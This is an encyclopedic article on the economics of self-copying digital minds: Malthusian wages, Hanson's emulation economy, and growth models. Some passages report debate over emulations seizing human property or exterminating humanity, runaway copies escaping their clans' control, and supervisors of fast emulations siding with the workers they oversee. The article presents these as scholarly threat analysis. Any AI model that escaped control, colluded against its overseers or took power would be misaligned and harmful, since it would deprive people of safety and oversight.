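# Economics of competing digital minds that copy themselves: population, wages and hardware limits

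## Copying, competition and subsistence

A digital mind is software that can do the work of a human mind. Engineers might build one from scratch, as artificial intelligence, or scan a particular person's brain and run a model of it on a computer. Writers call the second kind an emulation or, in older texts, an "upload". The economics depends on the fact that anyone with a suitable computer can copy software. Whether a digital mind would be conscious is a separate question that does not affect the economics.

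Since the 1990s, a small number of economists and futurists have asked what would happen if many digital minds, or their owners, competed and no central authority set their number. The best-known answer is that the number of minds would grow enormously, total output would rise, and pay per worker would fall until it just covered the cost of the computer the worker runs on. The reasoning is mostly old, combining Thomas Malthus's account of population with David Ricardo's account of machinery, both from the early industrial period.

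### Copies and children

The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that a couple can have about one child a year, and that the child takes roughly fifteen years to reach sexual maturity. Schooling and training add more time. A copy of a digital mind skips all of this. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson imagined a contract lawyer who runs as software. A copy of her would have her full training from its first moment and could start looking for clients the same day. Money and factory capacity would still limit the number of copies, because someone has to pay for and build each additional computer.

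Bostrom thought a population of uploads could double in days or less. That figure better describes how fast the software can be copied, because a copy does no work until it has a computer to run on. The population's growth therefore depends on how fast manufacturers can add computers. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) observe in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that manufacturers have reason to keep adding them as long as the work done on a new computer covers the cost of making it.

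### What sets a wage

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) uses the example of a shop with one ice-cream machine. If one worker makes 60 cones an hour, two make 100 and three make 120, the third worker's marginal product, the extra output from adding that worker, is 20 cones an hour. The owner will not pay a third worker more than those 20 cones are worth, and if the three workers are interchangeable, the owner need not pay the other two more either. Under competition, the marginal product of the last worker sets the wage for all of them.

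A new machine can raise or lower that wage, depending on whether it complements labor or substitutes for it. A complement makes an input more useful and raises its price, as carriages did for horses, while a substitute takes the input's place and lowers its price, as cars did. One machine can be both. Hanson's later paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* points out that a computer that takes over one job competes with the person who held it but makes the remaining human jobs more valuable, because each job is worth more when people or machines do the others well.

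The last piece is the fixed factor, an input whose supply nobody can expand. Farmland is the standard example: a country can add farmhands much more easily than fields. For an economy of land and labour, Bouscasse and colleagues write the wage as

W = (1 − α) · A · (Z / L)^α

where W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land, L is the number of workers, and α measures how strongly output depends on land. If α is one half, four times as many workers on the same land each earn half as much.

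### Malthus, and how incomes got away

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Thomas Malthus worked out what happens when the number of workers grows on a fixed amount of land. The population of the United States, where land was plentiful, had doubled in 25 years, and he took that as the rate of growth when little limits it. He assumed that Britain could increase its food production every 25 years by the amount it then produced, which he considered generous. At these rates, Britain's population would grow from about seven million to 112 million in a century, but it would have food for only 35 million.

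Falling wages would stop the population from getting that far. Malthus reasoned that when food that used to feed seven million people must feed seven and a half or eight million, labourers outnumber the work available, so pay falls while food prices rise. People put off marriage or cannot rear the children they have, and the population stops growing. Cheap labour then encourages farmers to cultivate new land. The food supply catches up with the population, families grow again, and the cycle repeats around much the same low income.

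Malthus was willing to suppose that output could grow forever. He still expected misery, because he took population to be "a power of a superior order" that could grow faster than output.

English records fit the Malthusian model well for several centuries. Plague cut the population by half between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. As the population recovered over the next century and a half, wages fell again. Bouscasse and colleagues find that by 1630 England had almost exactly the same combination of wages and population as in 1300. They estimate that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew about 2 percent a decade until 1800 and about 5 percent a decade between 1810 and 1860, while steam power made production less dependent on land. Wages rose sharply after 1800.

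Gains of 5 percent a decade are small enough that a population doubling every 25 years would have cancelled them out. But English families responded slowly to higher incomes. A doubling of real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and before industrialisation the population took more than a century to recover half its losses from a plague. Population growth did push wages down, as Malthus argued, but so slowly that they could stay well above their old level for generations. This seems the most useful finding in the historical record for the present subject, because it shows that Malthus's mechanism was weak where it depended on population responding to income.

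The gap between population growth and economic growth has since widened. World population growth peaked at 2.3 percent a year in 1963 and is now 0.9 percent, according to Our World in Data. Even the American rate that impressed Malthus was about 2.8 percent a year, below the 4.3 percent that Hanson treats as the familiar growth rate of world output. Bostrom says population has not caught up because people want fewer children than they could support and because they reproduce slowly. The second reason does not apply to digital minds that can quickly copy themselves.

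So for a Malthusian economy to return, population must again be able to grow faster than output. Digital minds could meet this condition even though the computers they run on are part of output. The number of minds could double in a year in which output grows by 4 percent, provided computers get cheaper or a larger share of output goes into building them.

### Fifty dollars an hour and two dollars an hour

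Suppose every worker in a trade, human or digital, earns 50 dollars an hour. A digital mind's hardware rent, which covers use of the computer, electricity, cooling and space, is 2 dollars an hour. Whoever pays for another copy makes a profit of 48 dollars an hour, so investors order more copies.

Computers soon run short. Suppose manufacturers can at first supply only enough of them for the workforce to grow fourfold. If α is one half and land, other machinery and technology stay fixed, the wage falls to 25 dollars. The rent on a computer rises, because an investor who can earn 25 dollars on it will outbid someone who offers 10, and the bidding continues until the rent reaches 25. At this stage the profit from copying goes to whoever already owns computers.

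When a computer costs 2 dollars an hour to supply and rents for 25, investors have a strong incentive to build another chip factory. Each new batch of machines adds workers and lowers both the wage and the rent. Investors stop building when the rent no longer exceeds the cost of supplying one more machine. The point at which they stop depends on how mass production changes that cost. The table shows two hypothetical cases. In one, the cost stays at 2 dollars however many computers the factories make. In the other, scarce materials and electricity push it up, so that it doubles with every sixteenfold increase in the workforce.

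| Workers, as a multiple of the start | Hourly wage | Hourly cost of one more computer, if flat | Hourly cost of one more computer, if rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 4 | $25.00 | $2.00 | $2.83 |
| 16 | $12.50 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| 73 | $5.85 | $2.00 | $5.85 |
| 625 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $10.00 |

With flat hardware costs, copying continues until there are 625 times as many workers, each earning 2 dollars. With rising costs, it stops at 73 times as many workers, each earning 5.85 dollars. In both cases a copy's whole wage pays for its hardware, so it earns a subsistence wage, just enough to keep running. A person in the same trade earns the same wage, which Shulman and Bostrom say may not be enough for a human to live on.

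Total output has meanwhile grown 25-fold in the flat-cost case, and half of it goes to the owners of land and other inputs in fixed supply. Low wages therefore occur alongside great wealth, which is easy to miss if one associates Malthus only with famine.

Better technology ends up increasing the number of minds instead of the wage. If productivity doubles, the original workforce would earn 100 dollars an hour, but with flat costs, copying brings the wage back to 2 dollars and leaves 2,500 times as many workers as at the start. The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, in which wages converge on the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work.

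It is much less clear how long the fall from 50 to 2 would take. *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, an essay from January 2025, contrasts two well-supported lines of economic reasoning. When the number of workers rises, people find new productive work for them, which keeps the value of labour up. When demand for a manufactured good rises, factories expand and the price comes down. A digital mind is both a worker and a manufactured good, so its price at any moment depends on which process is faster. If new uses for minds kept appearing faster than factories could supply computers, wages and rents could both stay far above cost for as long as that lasted. The table leaves out this possibility because it holds demand constant.

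### What the argument assumes

Everything above assumes that nobody can stop the copying. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control such things as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could ration copies if it chose to. The term is broader than world government. A dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine could each be a singleton, and so could a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. A world government with independent space colonies within reach would not be one. A multipolar world has several competing powers and no singleton. It can have plenty of law, but if one country bans copying, its neighbour may still allow it.

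Within a multipolar world the argument needs four further things.

- Copying has to be cheap. The hardware rent must start well below the wage, and factories must be able to add computers without the cost running away.
- Digital minds must be near-perfect substitutes for human workers. Automation so far has mostly taken over particular tasks, and average wages have risen through two centuries of it, as Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* acknowledges. If some necessary task still needs a person, cheap digital labour may be that person's complement and raise their pay.
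- There must be competition. Hanson's version requires enough willing copies that they cannot conspire to keep their wages high. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading guide to a chapter of Bostrom's later book on the subject, also lists rapid introduction, light regulation and strong protection of property.
- Someone must be willing to make the copies, whether an owner after profit or a mind that likes the idea of more minds like itself. Most need not be willing. A few would do, since those few are the ones who multiply.

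The worked example also made a simplifying assumption that is not on the list, that the number of workers grows while everything they work with stays fixed. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that when machines can do all the work of production, growth speeds up dramatically and labour's share of income falls, but wages may rise or fall depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical change. The conclusion that wages fall therefore applies to a world in which some input stays scarce while labour becomes plentiful.

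### From Ricardo to Hanson

The real wages of English handloom weavers more than halved between 1806 and 1820, according to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024). In 1819 David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, was still telling the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. By 1821 he had changed his mind, and he wrote in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* that replacing labour with machinery was "often very injurious" to labourers.

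Ricardo made his argument with a numerical example. A capitalist spends £13,000 a year on wages and makes £2,000 profit. One year he sets half his men to building a machine, so they produce only half the usual food and necessaries. His capital is worth as much as before and his profit is still £2,000, but he has only £5,500 left to spend on wages the following year. He is no worse off, but the men he can no longer employ are. Ricardo added a second case, closer to the modern one, in which the substitute lives on the same resource as the worker it displaces. A farmer takes the food that supported fifty men and gives it to horses, because horses return more.

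Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. He wrote that inventions arrive gradually and that the higher profits lead to savings that employ people again. He also thought that capital kept at home would always need some labour, since "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men". In *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery* (1988), Paul Samuelson confirmed the pessimistic half of Ricardo's chapter on machinery with an example about robots. If the labour supply adjusts to keep wages at subsistence, an invention can raise the income of landowners and capitalists while the population shrinks and total wages fall by more than that gain.

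For most of the time in between, machines had complemented workers more than they replaced them, and most economists expected that to continue. John Maynard Keynes and Wassily Leontief were among the few who did not. Ricardo's remaining reassurance does not apply to the emulations described in Hanson's 1994 essay, which need no human operators because they can do whatever a human would have done, including building more machines. Emulations are also workers, so they count as population in Malthus's sense, and their numbers can grow as fast as factories can make computers and lenders will finance them.

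## Hanson's case that copying drives wages down to the cost of hardware

An investor with a spare computer still needs an emulated worker to run on it. The emulation can refuse, because it is a model of a particular person and has that person's preferences. Hanson therefore starts his 1994 essay by asking why anyone would let copies of herself enter a trade in which pay is falling.

### The lawyer's minimum income

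The contract lawyer in Hanson's essay is indifferent to sharing the world with more people like herself. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start without her job, her spouse or her paintings, all of which she would keep. Hanson supposes that she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. For that, the copy's wages, plus interest on any savings it starts with, must cover some minimum standard of living.

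The copy can even begin in debt. Suppose contract lawyers earn 50 dollars an hour, the hardware rents for 2 dollars an hour, and the lawyer would find life worth living on 12 dollars an hour, including rent. A copy could pay up to 38 dollars an hour to whoever financed it and still find life worth living. Her minimum will be a little lower if she enjoys the company of copies and a little higher if she minds competing with them. She keeps agreeing to more copies as long as the wage is above this minimum.

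Hanson allows that most emulations might refuse such an offer. Their refusal wouldn't keep wages up, because copies of the willing lawyer would keep entering the trade until the wage fell to 12 dollars. If another lawyer would accept 5 dollars, copies of her would then lower the wage to that level. The trade would end up with many more lawyers, but many of the original ones would lose their work, and a large fraction of the new workforce would be copies of one person. This holds as long as there are too many willing emulations for them to agree on a higher wage.

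Copying can also drive down wages in a trade where no emulation has any experience, since a copy can borrow to pay for training as well as for a computer. Hanson expected wages to fall later in some trades than in others. Janitors would be safe for longer than programmers because early emulations would lack good bodies. A large family of copies might also do badly at creative work because its members think alike. That likeness could help in contract law, since a client who has dealt with one copy knows what to expect from the next.

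### Which values survive

Hanson describes two limits at which wages could stop falling. Wages reach a values limit when almost no capable emulation thinks another copy is worth making at the current wage. They reach a subsistence limit when a worker cannot cut its living costs further without losing more than it saves. For example, an emulation has passed the subsistence limit if it gives up rest to save 10 cents an hour but produces 20 cents less because it is tired.

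The values limit would come first if people kept their current values, because few people productive enough to be worth copying would work for bare subsistence. But copying favors workers who accept less. Once the lawyer who accepts 5 dollars has a million copies and the lawyer who wants 12 has none, the typical lawyer accepts 5. A copy also starts with all of its original's values, whereas human children only partly share their parents'. Lenders speed up this change, because capable borrowers who can live on little are the most likely to repay. Hanson expected the values limit to give way quickly, leaving a population that values life "even when life is hard or short".

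Hanson thought that lineages that simply make the most copies would lead for a while and then lose. Suppose two lineages start with equal wealth in an economy where well-invested wealth doubles every period. The first keeps a tenth of its wealth in copies, all in jobs that earn the full return. The second likes having copies around and keeps half its wealth in copies that earn only enough to keep running, so its wealth grows by half each period. At first the second lineage has five times as many copies as the first. After six periods the first has more copies, and after twelve it has six times as many copies and over thirty times the wealth.

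Hanson therefore expected selection to favour lineages that earn the highest long-run financial return on everything they buy, including copies, skills and leisure. Emulations in these lineages would spend on rest or luxuries only when doing so pays for itself. They would also take gambles that most people would refuse. For example, a lineage might make a copy that will probably go broke and lose its computer, if the occasional success pays enough.

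### From one lawyer to a thousand clans

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes a society built on this argument ("em" is his word for an emulation). The book assumes that emulations arrive well before anyone can write software as capable as a person. In an io9 interview, *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he estimated that at the past rate of progress artificial intelligence would need two to four centuries to match humans in most areas. That forecast has held up poorly, since AI systems already do much skilled work and nobody has yet emulated a human brain. But the argument about wages does not depend on the forecast. When no original person exists to ask for a minimum income, the owner of the software compares only the wage and the cost of another copy, and the lawyer's 12 dollars is no longer part of the calculation.

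Hanson calls all the copies of one original human a clan. He expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of his book, mentions clans of billions or even trillions of copies. Employers can all hire copies of the best workers, so the typical emulation is about as exceptional as today's Olympic gold medallists and heads of state.

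But exceptional ability earns almost nothing extra, because it is no longer scarce. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on the blog Econlib, the book gives the example of lawyers and janitors. Employers today economise on lawyers because they cost more than janitors. If copying makes both equally plentiful, employers will hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

### The wage rule

Hanson gave io9 a rule for what each kind of job would pay once factories can turn out computers quickly. In symbols it is

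W = h + T / N + m

where W is the hourly wage, h is the hardware rent, T is the cost of training one emulation for the job, spread over the hours it will work, N is the number of trained copies, and m is whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job.

The last term is included because a clan with no rival could charge as much as the customer was willing to pay. Once a second clan has trained for the job, the two bid the price down. The second clan can foresee this, so it will not pay for the training unless it expects to earn more than its costs.

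Suppose training a contract lawyer costs 200,000 dollars and the skill stays useful for 20,000 hours of work, so the training cost per hour of work, T, is 10 dollars. Suppose also that the hardware rent is 2 dollars an hour and the margin is 20 cents.

| Trained copies | Hardware rent | Training, per hour worked | Margin | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 | $12.20 |
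| 10 | $2.00 | $1.00 | $0.20 | $3.20 |
| 100 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $0.20 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | $2.00 | $0.01 | $0.20 | $2.21 |
| 1,000,000 | $2.00 | $0.00001 | $0.20 | $2.20 |

The clan spends the same 200,000 dollars on training in every row. With a million copies, each one has to earn back only 20 cents over its career, whereas a law school has to teach every human student separately. Most of the fall happens early, since a hundred copies are enough to bring the training cost down to 10 cents an hour. Only very specialised jobs, which need just a handful of workers, would still pay a noticeable premium for training.

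The margin of wages over hardware cost is harder to pin down. If a clan wants a fixed sum before it will enter a trade, the margin per copy shrinks as the number of copies grows, just as the training cost per copy does. If it wants a profit on every hour worked, wages stay permanently above the hardware rent. Hanson's own figures vary. In the summary of *The Age of Em*, almost all wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once a thousand scanned humans compete for jobs and there are a thousand useful adjustments to their minds. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) asked whether wages would be 50 percent above subsistence or 1 percent. A reply beneath it, evidently from Hanson, gave 10 percent as a guess at the typical figure.

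A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, argued that even 10 percent could not last. Free computer time goes to the highest bidder, and an emulation that will otherwise stop running will bid all it earns, so any worker with income to spare would lose its place to a copy willing to work for a cent less. Hanson answered that clans would prevent this by contract. A clan pays for training and marketing in return for a share of each copy's wages, so the copy cannot agree to a job that pays bare subsistence, and clans without such contracts go bankrupt. The reader replied that a single runaway copy could break the arrangement by selling the same skill for less.

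Both of them have a point. A clan will not invest in training unless it can enforce its contracts, but to enforce them it must keep control of every copy of a mind that may want to escape. The table suggests that the dispute matters little to an employer, who pays about 2 dollars either way. It matters more to the worker, whose only income beyond the cost of running is the 20 cents.

### Speed and short-lived copies

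An emulation on a faster computer thinks faster. Hanson told io9 that running a mind at twice the speed would cost about twice as much, and *The Age of Em* applies this to speeds from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. An hour of subjective experience therefore costs about the same whether the mind is fast or slow, so the wage rule works at any speed if one counts hours as the worker experiences them.

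The typical worker in the book runs a thousand times faster than a human. Hanson expects minds to grow inflexible after a few subjective centuries, and he wants a career to fit within one doubling of the economy. If the economy doubles in a month, a worker at this speed experiences about 83 years in that time.

Emulations could also retire cheaply by slowing down. A computer that costs 2 dollars an hour at human speed would cost less than 2 cents a year at a millionth of that speed. The cost can't fall to zero, because a mind takes up memory however slowly it runs. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* reports Hanson's middle estimate that the slowest emulations would run at one ten-billionth of human speed.

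Rest is a bigger expense than speed. An emulation that works eight hours and rests for sixteen needs a computer for the whole day, so each hour of work costs three hours of hardware rent. Hanson's solution is a short-lived copy, which he calls a "spur". It starts the day rested, does its task, and then stops for good or retires to a slow computer. Per hour of work, a spur costs a third as much as an eight-hour worker and half as much as the twelve-hour workers Hanson expects. Because of this saving, he expects spurs to do most work, even though the clan loses what they learn on the job.

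The plan depends on emulations that do not mind ending. Hanson expects them to see ending as choosing not to remember part of their lives rather than as death. In the 1994 essay he compared it to forgetting a party after drinking too much, and he expected selection to favour people who see it that way. Reason's reviewer thought that ending spurs would likely cause conflict, since each spur would be a complete human mind with its own identity.

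### An economy that doubles every month

The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. As a working assumption, Hanson has an economy of emulations doubling every month, mainly because factories could then make workers as fast as they make other equipment. He offers two pieces of evidence, both quoted in Caplan's *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*.

One 3D printer can print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, the printer could reproduce itself in about a week, and if the other half took ten times as long, it would need about five weeks. Past growth suggests a similar doubling time for the whole economy. Farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies grew much faster again. Another jump of similar size would bring the economy's doubling time down to between a week and a month.

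Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, accepts much of the argument about wages. In a 2011 Econlib post, he summed up their agreement as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", referring to the economist Julian Simon, who thought growing populations made people richer. In this view, human wages would fall as low as the machines', but humans would live well on what they own. Caplan calls the idea that the economy would double every month the book's "single craziest claim". He argues that zoning rules alone could delay new factories, as could shortages of land and natural resources, or any essential task that still needed a human. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the growth rate.

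In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that someone could have said the same before farming or industry, and that a city or nation that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the world. Caplan answers in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* that faster growth runs into more obstacles, and he gives emulations at most a one-in-a-million chance of bringing monthly doubling.

Hanson's evidence seems too weak to support an estimate as precise as a month. He extrapolates from only two jumps, and the ten-fold allowance for the printer's missing half is a guess, even though that half includes the electronics, which matter most to an economy of computers. Caplan's estimate of one in a million is not much better supported, since it rests mostly on a general suspicion of dramatic forecasts. The argument that wages will fall doesn't depend on either figure, because the number of workers can outgrow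 output even when output grows slowly.

### Why Hanson thinks the result acceptable

Hanson's first reason is that total wealth rises, so almost everyone could gain. He pointed out in 1994 that a person who loses a salary but owns shares in the firms that lend to emulations receives part of what the emulations earn. Someone with enough such assets could "stop working, yet get richer and richer". Hanson urged readers to spread their savings widely beforehand, and preferred taxing copies to banning them.

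This would make humans rich, but their share of the economy would shrink. Suppose humans own everything at first, and their wealth doubles every two months while the economy doubles every month. After a year they would be 64 times richer but own less than 2 percent of the economy. Hanson expects their share to fall in this way because humans would invest less skilfully than emulations and spend more of their returns.

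People with nothing to invest are much worse off. According to a passage from the book that Caplan quotes on Econlib, humans with no assets, charity, government transfers or talent for theft "are likely to starve". The gains from an economy of emulations are large enough to prevent that, but the wage argument gives no reason to expect that any of them will go to people who live on their pay.

Hanson's other reason concerns the emulations. The lawyer agreed to be one of many poorer copies instead of a single richer person. Hanson compares her to parents who choose children over a life of leisure. Emulations also need not suffer the usual effects of poverty. *The Age of Em* describes workers without hunger, pain or sickness, who spend their free time in beautiful virtual surroundings that cost little compared with running a mind.

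Caplan once thought simulated surroundings might prevent Malthusian poverty altogether. In a 2009 post on Econlib, he asked why everyone could not have a simulated utopia and a rising income. Readers replied that computing power is limited, so a society has to choose between running better worlds and running more minds.

Caplan also argues that, on Hanson's own premises, humans would probably not keep their property for long. If emulations experience thousands of years in one human year, about a hundred of their generations pass in that time. Even if each generation had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human wealth, the chance over the year would be around 40 percent. Caplan expects humans to keep everything, because he thinks they would select docile emulations. Hanson replies that he offered only a "reasonable hope" that humans would keep their property. He argues that emulations would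 rely on the same courts and banks as humans, and that people today rarely rob retirees partly because doing so would threaten institutions everyone uses. After a debate in October 2016, Caplan reported on Econlib that Hanson saw a 30 percent chance of emulations exterminating humanity within a year. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30 percent. That is still a serious risk to weigh against the gain in wealth, particularly as Hanson expects the era to last only a year or two.

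### Free workers or docile property

The emulations in Hanson's account borrow money, choose jobs and decide whether to copy themselves. Caplan thinks most emulations would be property. He checked five random pages of Hanson's book and judged about 80 percent of the content wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted Caplan as disagreeing with 63 percent, and half of those disagreements came from Caplan's view that emulations would be as obedient as robots.

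Caplan (2016) expects the law to leave emulations unprotected because most people feel little sympathy for anything that is not human. Humans would decide whom to copy, and they would choose docile people. Caplan thinks past slave owners had a selfish reason to restrain their cruelty only because they could not tell how much a slave was capable of. An owner of emulations could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see what they achieved, and then demand the same from every other copy on pain of torture. Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious, and if they are not, he regards this arrangement as a splendid outcome for humans.

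Hanson answered in *The Future of Slavery*, which surveys the economics of slavery. Owners relied on pain for simple work that was easy to supervise, such as rowing galleys or picking cotton. Where the work required judgement or goodwill, they gave slaves more freedom and often let them keep some of their earnings. Slaves in cities in the American South commonly paid their owners a fixed sum plus a percentage of their income. Hanson expects most emulations to have complex jobs, and he thinks a lender collecting a debt could get about as much from them as an owner could, without damaging their motivation.

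Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, called some of the survey's statements "simply wrong", starting with its claim that slaves made up about 10 percent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. Caplan objects that the research on motivation deals with workers who are free to quit. His counterexample is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists did difficult and creative work quickly under threat of execution. Hanson replies that forced labourers in Stalin's Russia and Nazi Germany were not generally productive. Caplan agrees, but says the camps existed to crush enemies rather than to produce.

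Hanson also argues that slavery pays badly when wages are close to subsistence. The table above supports this. At a wage of 2.20 dollars an hour, an owner who takes everything beyond the running cost gains 20 cents an hour, but loses 22 cents if the slave does a tenth less work than a free worker would.

But wages would start above the cost of hardware. While emulations are rare and lawyers still earn 50 dollars an hour, the owner of an emulated lawyer could keep 48 dollars of that, and the laws about emulations may well be written then. Hanson answers that scanning at first destroys the brain, so the first emulations would be successful people who volunteered in a world that forbids slavery, and they would not have volunteered if they had expected to become slaves.

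Peter McCluskey, in a comment on Caplan's post, raised another difficulty, which concerns supervision. A human owner who checks once a day on workers running a thousand times faster sees them about once every three years of the workers' time. Owners would need fast emulations as overseers, and those overseers might sympathise with the workers.

Caplan argues in *Robin's Turing Test* that docile slaves are more profitable because owners need not spend anything on frightening them. Hanson responds in *My Caplan Turing Test* that selecting for docility above other qualities would be worthwhile only if rebellion were common and expensive. Slavery would then have high costs, and an owner who relied on extreme docility to prevent rebellion would lose the initiative and creativity that complex work requires. Hanson adds in *Alexander on Age of Em* that even breaks and wandering thoughts help people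 work well, so removing them would not produce better workers.

The most direct evidence available is that today's best workers are not docile, but those workers can quit. In his 1994 essay, Hanson also expected lenders to look for candidates with "extreme and pliable values". Selection for pliability would move emulations part of the way towards what Caplan describes, even if they remained legally free.

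Labour costs much the same whether the copies are free or owned. A customer pays for hardware, a little training, and either a free worker's margin or an owner's supervision. Hanson's defence of the low wage is weaker than this conclusion about price, because it depends on the copies having chosen a poor life over none. He concedes that where slavery is legal, one productive slave could supply copies for every job that employers prefer to fill with slaves, much as one willing lawyer could fill every job in her trade with copies.

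## Hanson's model of how fast output, population and wages would change

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a post to a mailing list, sketched an answer to how fast wages would fall as digital minds copied themselves, and how fast the economy would grow in the meantime. He argued that the slow growth of the human workforce holds back the whole economy. Digital minds would remove that limit, and growth would then depend on how fast computers improve. Hanson suggested turning the idea into an ordinary growth model, and did so himself that autumn in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*.

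### One equation for output

Hanson wanted a conservative estimate, so he took a textbook model of growth and changed as little of it as possible. Output depends on technology and three inputs:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Y is the economy's yearly output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is the stock of ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories, roads and education. The exponents measure how strongly output depends on each input. The exponent on labour is α, a symbol the earlier wage equation used for land. If α is 0.25, 10 percent more labour raises output by about 2.4 percent.

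Labour is L = H + U, where H is the number of human workers and U is the number of digital minds. One digital mind can replace one human in any job. An ordinary computer in M complements workers, while a computer that runs a digital mind substitutes for them.

Hanson's three exponents add up to less than one, so doubling all three inputs less than doubles output. A natural reason is that land and some other inputs stay fixed. In his main example, the exponents add up to 0.77, which leaves 0.23 for the fixed inputs.

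People either consume the economy's output or spend it on new capital. A computer costs P units of output, whether it runs ordinary software or a digital mind, and P falls at a steady rate.

### Why the wage becomes the rent on a computer

Suppose a computer powerful enough to run a mind costs 10,000 dollars, the interest rate is 6 percent, and computer prices halve every two years. Halving every two years is a continuous fall of about 35 percent a year. An investor who buys the computer gives up interest at a rate of 600 dollars a year and loses another 3,500 dollars a year as new machines get cheaper. She will buy only if the computer earns at least 4,100 dollars a year, and competition among investors keeps it from earning more for long. So

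rent = (I − growth rate of P) × P

where I is the interest rate. The growth rate of P is negative while prices fall, so subtracting it raises the rent.

An investor can use a computer for ordinary software or for a digital mind, and will choose whichever pays more. If digital minds earn more, investors run more of them, which lowers wages until both uses pay the same. From then on, humans and digital minds both earn a wage equal to the rent on a computer.

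At an earlier stage, when the same computer costs a million dollars, its rent is about 410,000 dollars a year, so nobody uses it to replace a worker who earns 50,000. During this period wages rise with output per person, as they have for two centuries. They start to fall when the computer's price drops to about 120,000 dollars and its rent matches the worker's wage. By the time the computer costs 10,000 dollars, the wage is 4,100.

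These figures hold the interest rate at 6 percent, but faster growth would raise it. With the simple investor preferences in Hanson's example, the interest rate equals the growth rate plus a constant for impatience. If the interest rate rose from 6 to 47 percent, the rent on a 10,000-dollar computer would double to about 8,200 dollars. This one-time increase would offset two years of falling computer prices. Once growth settles at its new rate, the interest rate stops rising and wages fall as fast as computer prices.

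### From 4.3 percent to 45 percent

Hanson's main example sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. The human population grows by 1.5 percent a year and general technology by 1 percent, while computer prices halve every two years.

The growth rate of output, g, is the growth rate of technology plus each input's growth rate multiplied by its exponent. In steady growth, ordinary capital grows as fast as output. Spending on computers does too, but each dollar buys more computers every year, so their number grows faster than output by the 34.7 percent a year at which prices fall. Before anyone runs digital minds, labour grows only as fast as the human population, and

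g = 1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.5 × g + 0.02 × (g + 34.7%)

The solution is 4.3 percent a year, which doubles output every 16 years. Once digital minds do most of the work, labour grows as fast as the number of computers:

g = 1% + 0.5 × g + 0.27 × (g + 34.7%)

Now the solution is 45 percent, and output doubles in about 18 months.

Part of the jump comes from the larger role of computers. Cheaper computers used to add 0.7 percentage points a year directly, because computers had an exponent of only 0.02. With labour included, the exponent is 0.27 and they add 9.4 points. The rest comes from reinvestment. Output is now invested in new digital workers as well as new factories, so any improvement in technology has about twice its previous effect on growth. Human population growth drops out of the equation because humans are now a negligible part of the workforce.

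Wages fall 35 percent a year, as fast as computer prices. The number of digital minds grows about 80 percent a year, the sum of the 45 percent growth in output and the 35 percent fall in wages, and doubles about every ten months. After ten years at these rates, the economy produces 90 times as much with about 2,900 times as many digital minds, and a wage of 50,000 dollars has fallen to about 1,600. People who own a constant fraction of all capital are 90 times richer as a group.

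Whether the digital workers have become poorer depends on what they buy. An hour's wage buys one thirty-second as much food or furniture as it did ten years earlier, but it still covers an hour's rent on a computer, because the wage always equals that rent.

### How much depends on cheaper computers

The following calculation is not in Hanson's paper. It puts slower falls in computer prices into his equation and leaves his other numbers alone.

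| Computer prices | Growth without digital minds | Growth with digital minds | Time for output to double, with digital minds | Growth in number of digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve every 2 years | 4.3% | 45% | 18 months | 80% |
| Halve every 4 years | 3.6% | 25% | 2.8 years | 42% |
| Halve every 8 years | 3.2% | 15% | 4.8 years | 23% |
| Stay flat | 2.9% | 4.3% | 16 years | 4.3% |

If computers stop getting cheaper, digital minds raise growth only from 2.9 to 4.3 percent, about the rate Hanson's model gives for today's economy. So the explosive growth in his example comes from hardware getting ever cheaper. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson argued that the ability to make workers as fast as the economy needs them could by itself "easily double or quadruple growth rates", but in his model it raises the growth rate by only about half.

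That result depends heavily on the 0.23 share that Hanson left for fixed inputs. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, show that if an economy has a fixed factor such as land, its growth rate under full automation equals the growth rate of technology divided by the fixed factor's share of output. The last row of the table follows this rule, since 1 percent divided by 0.23 is 4.3 percent. If land's share were 5 percent, the same 1 percent technology growth would produce growth of 20 percent a year, even with flat computer prices. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review, finds that with no fixed factor, explosive growth is plausible at constant hardware prices, provided that an AI able to replace a worker is cheap enough to build. This is because investors can then accumulate labour as they accumulate machines.

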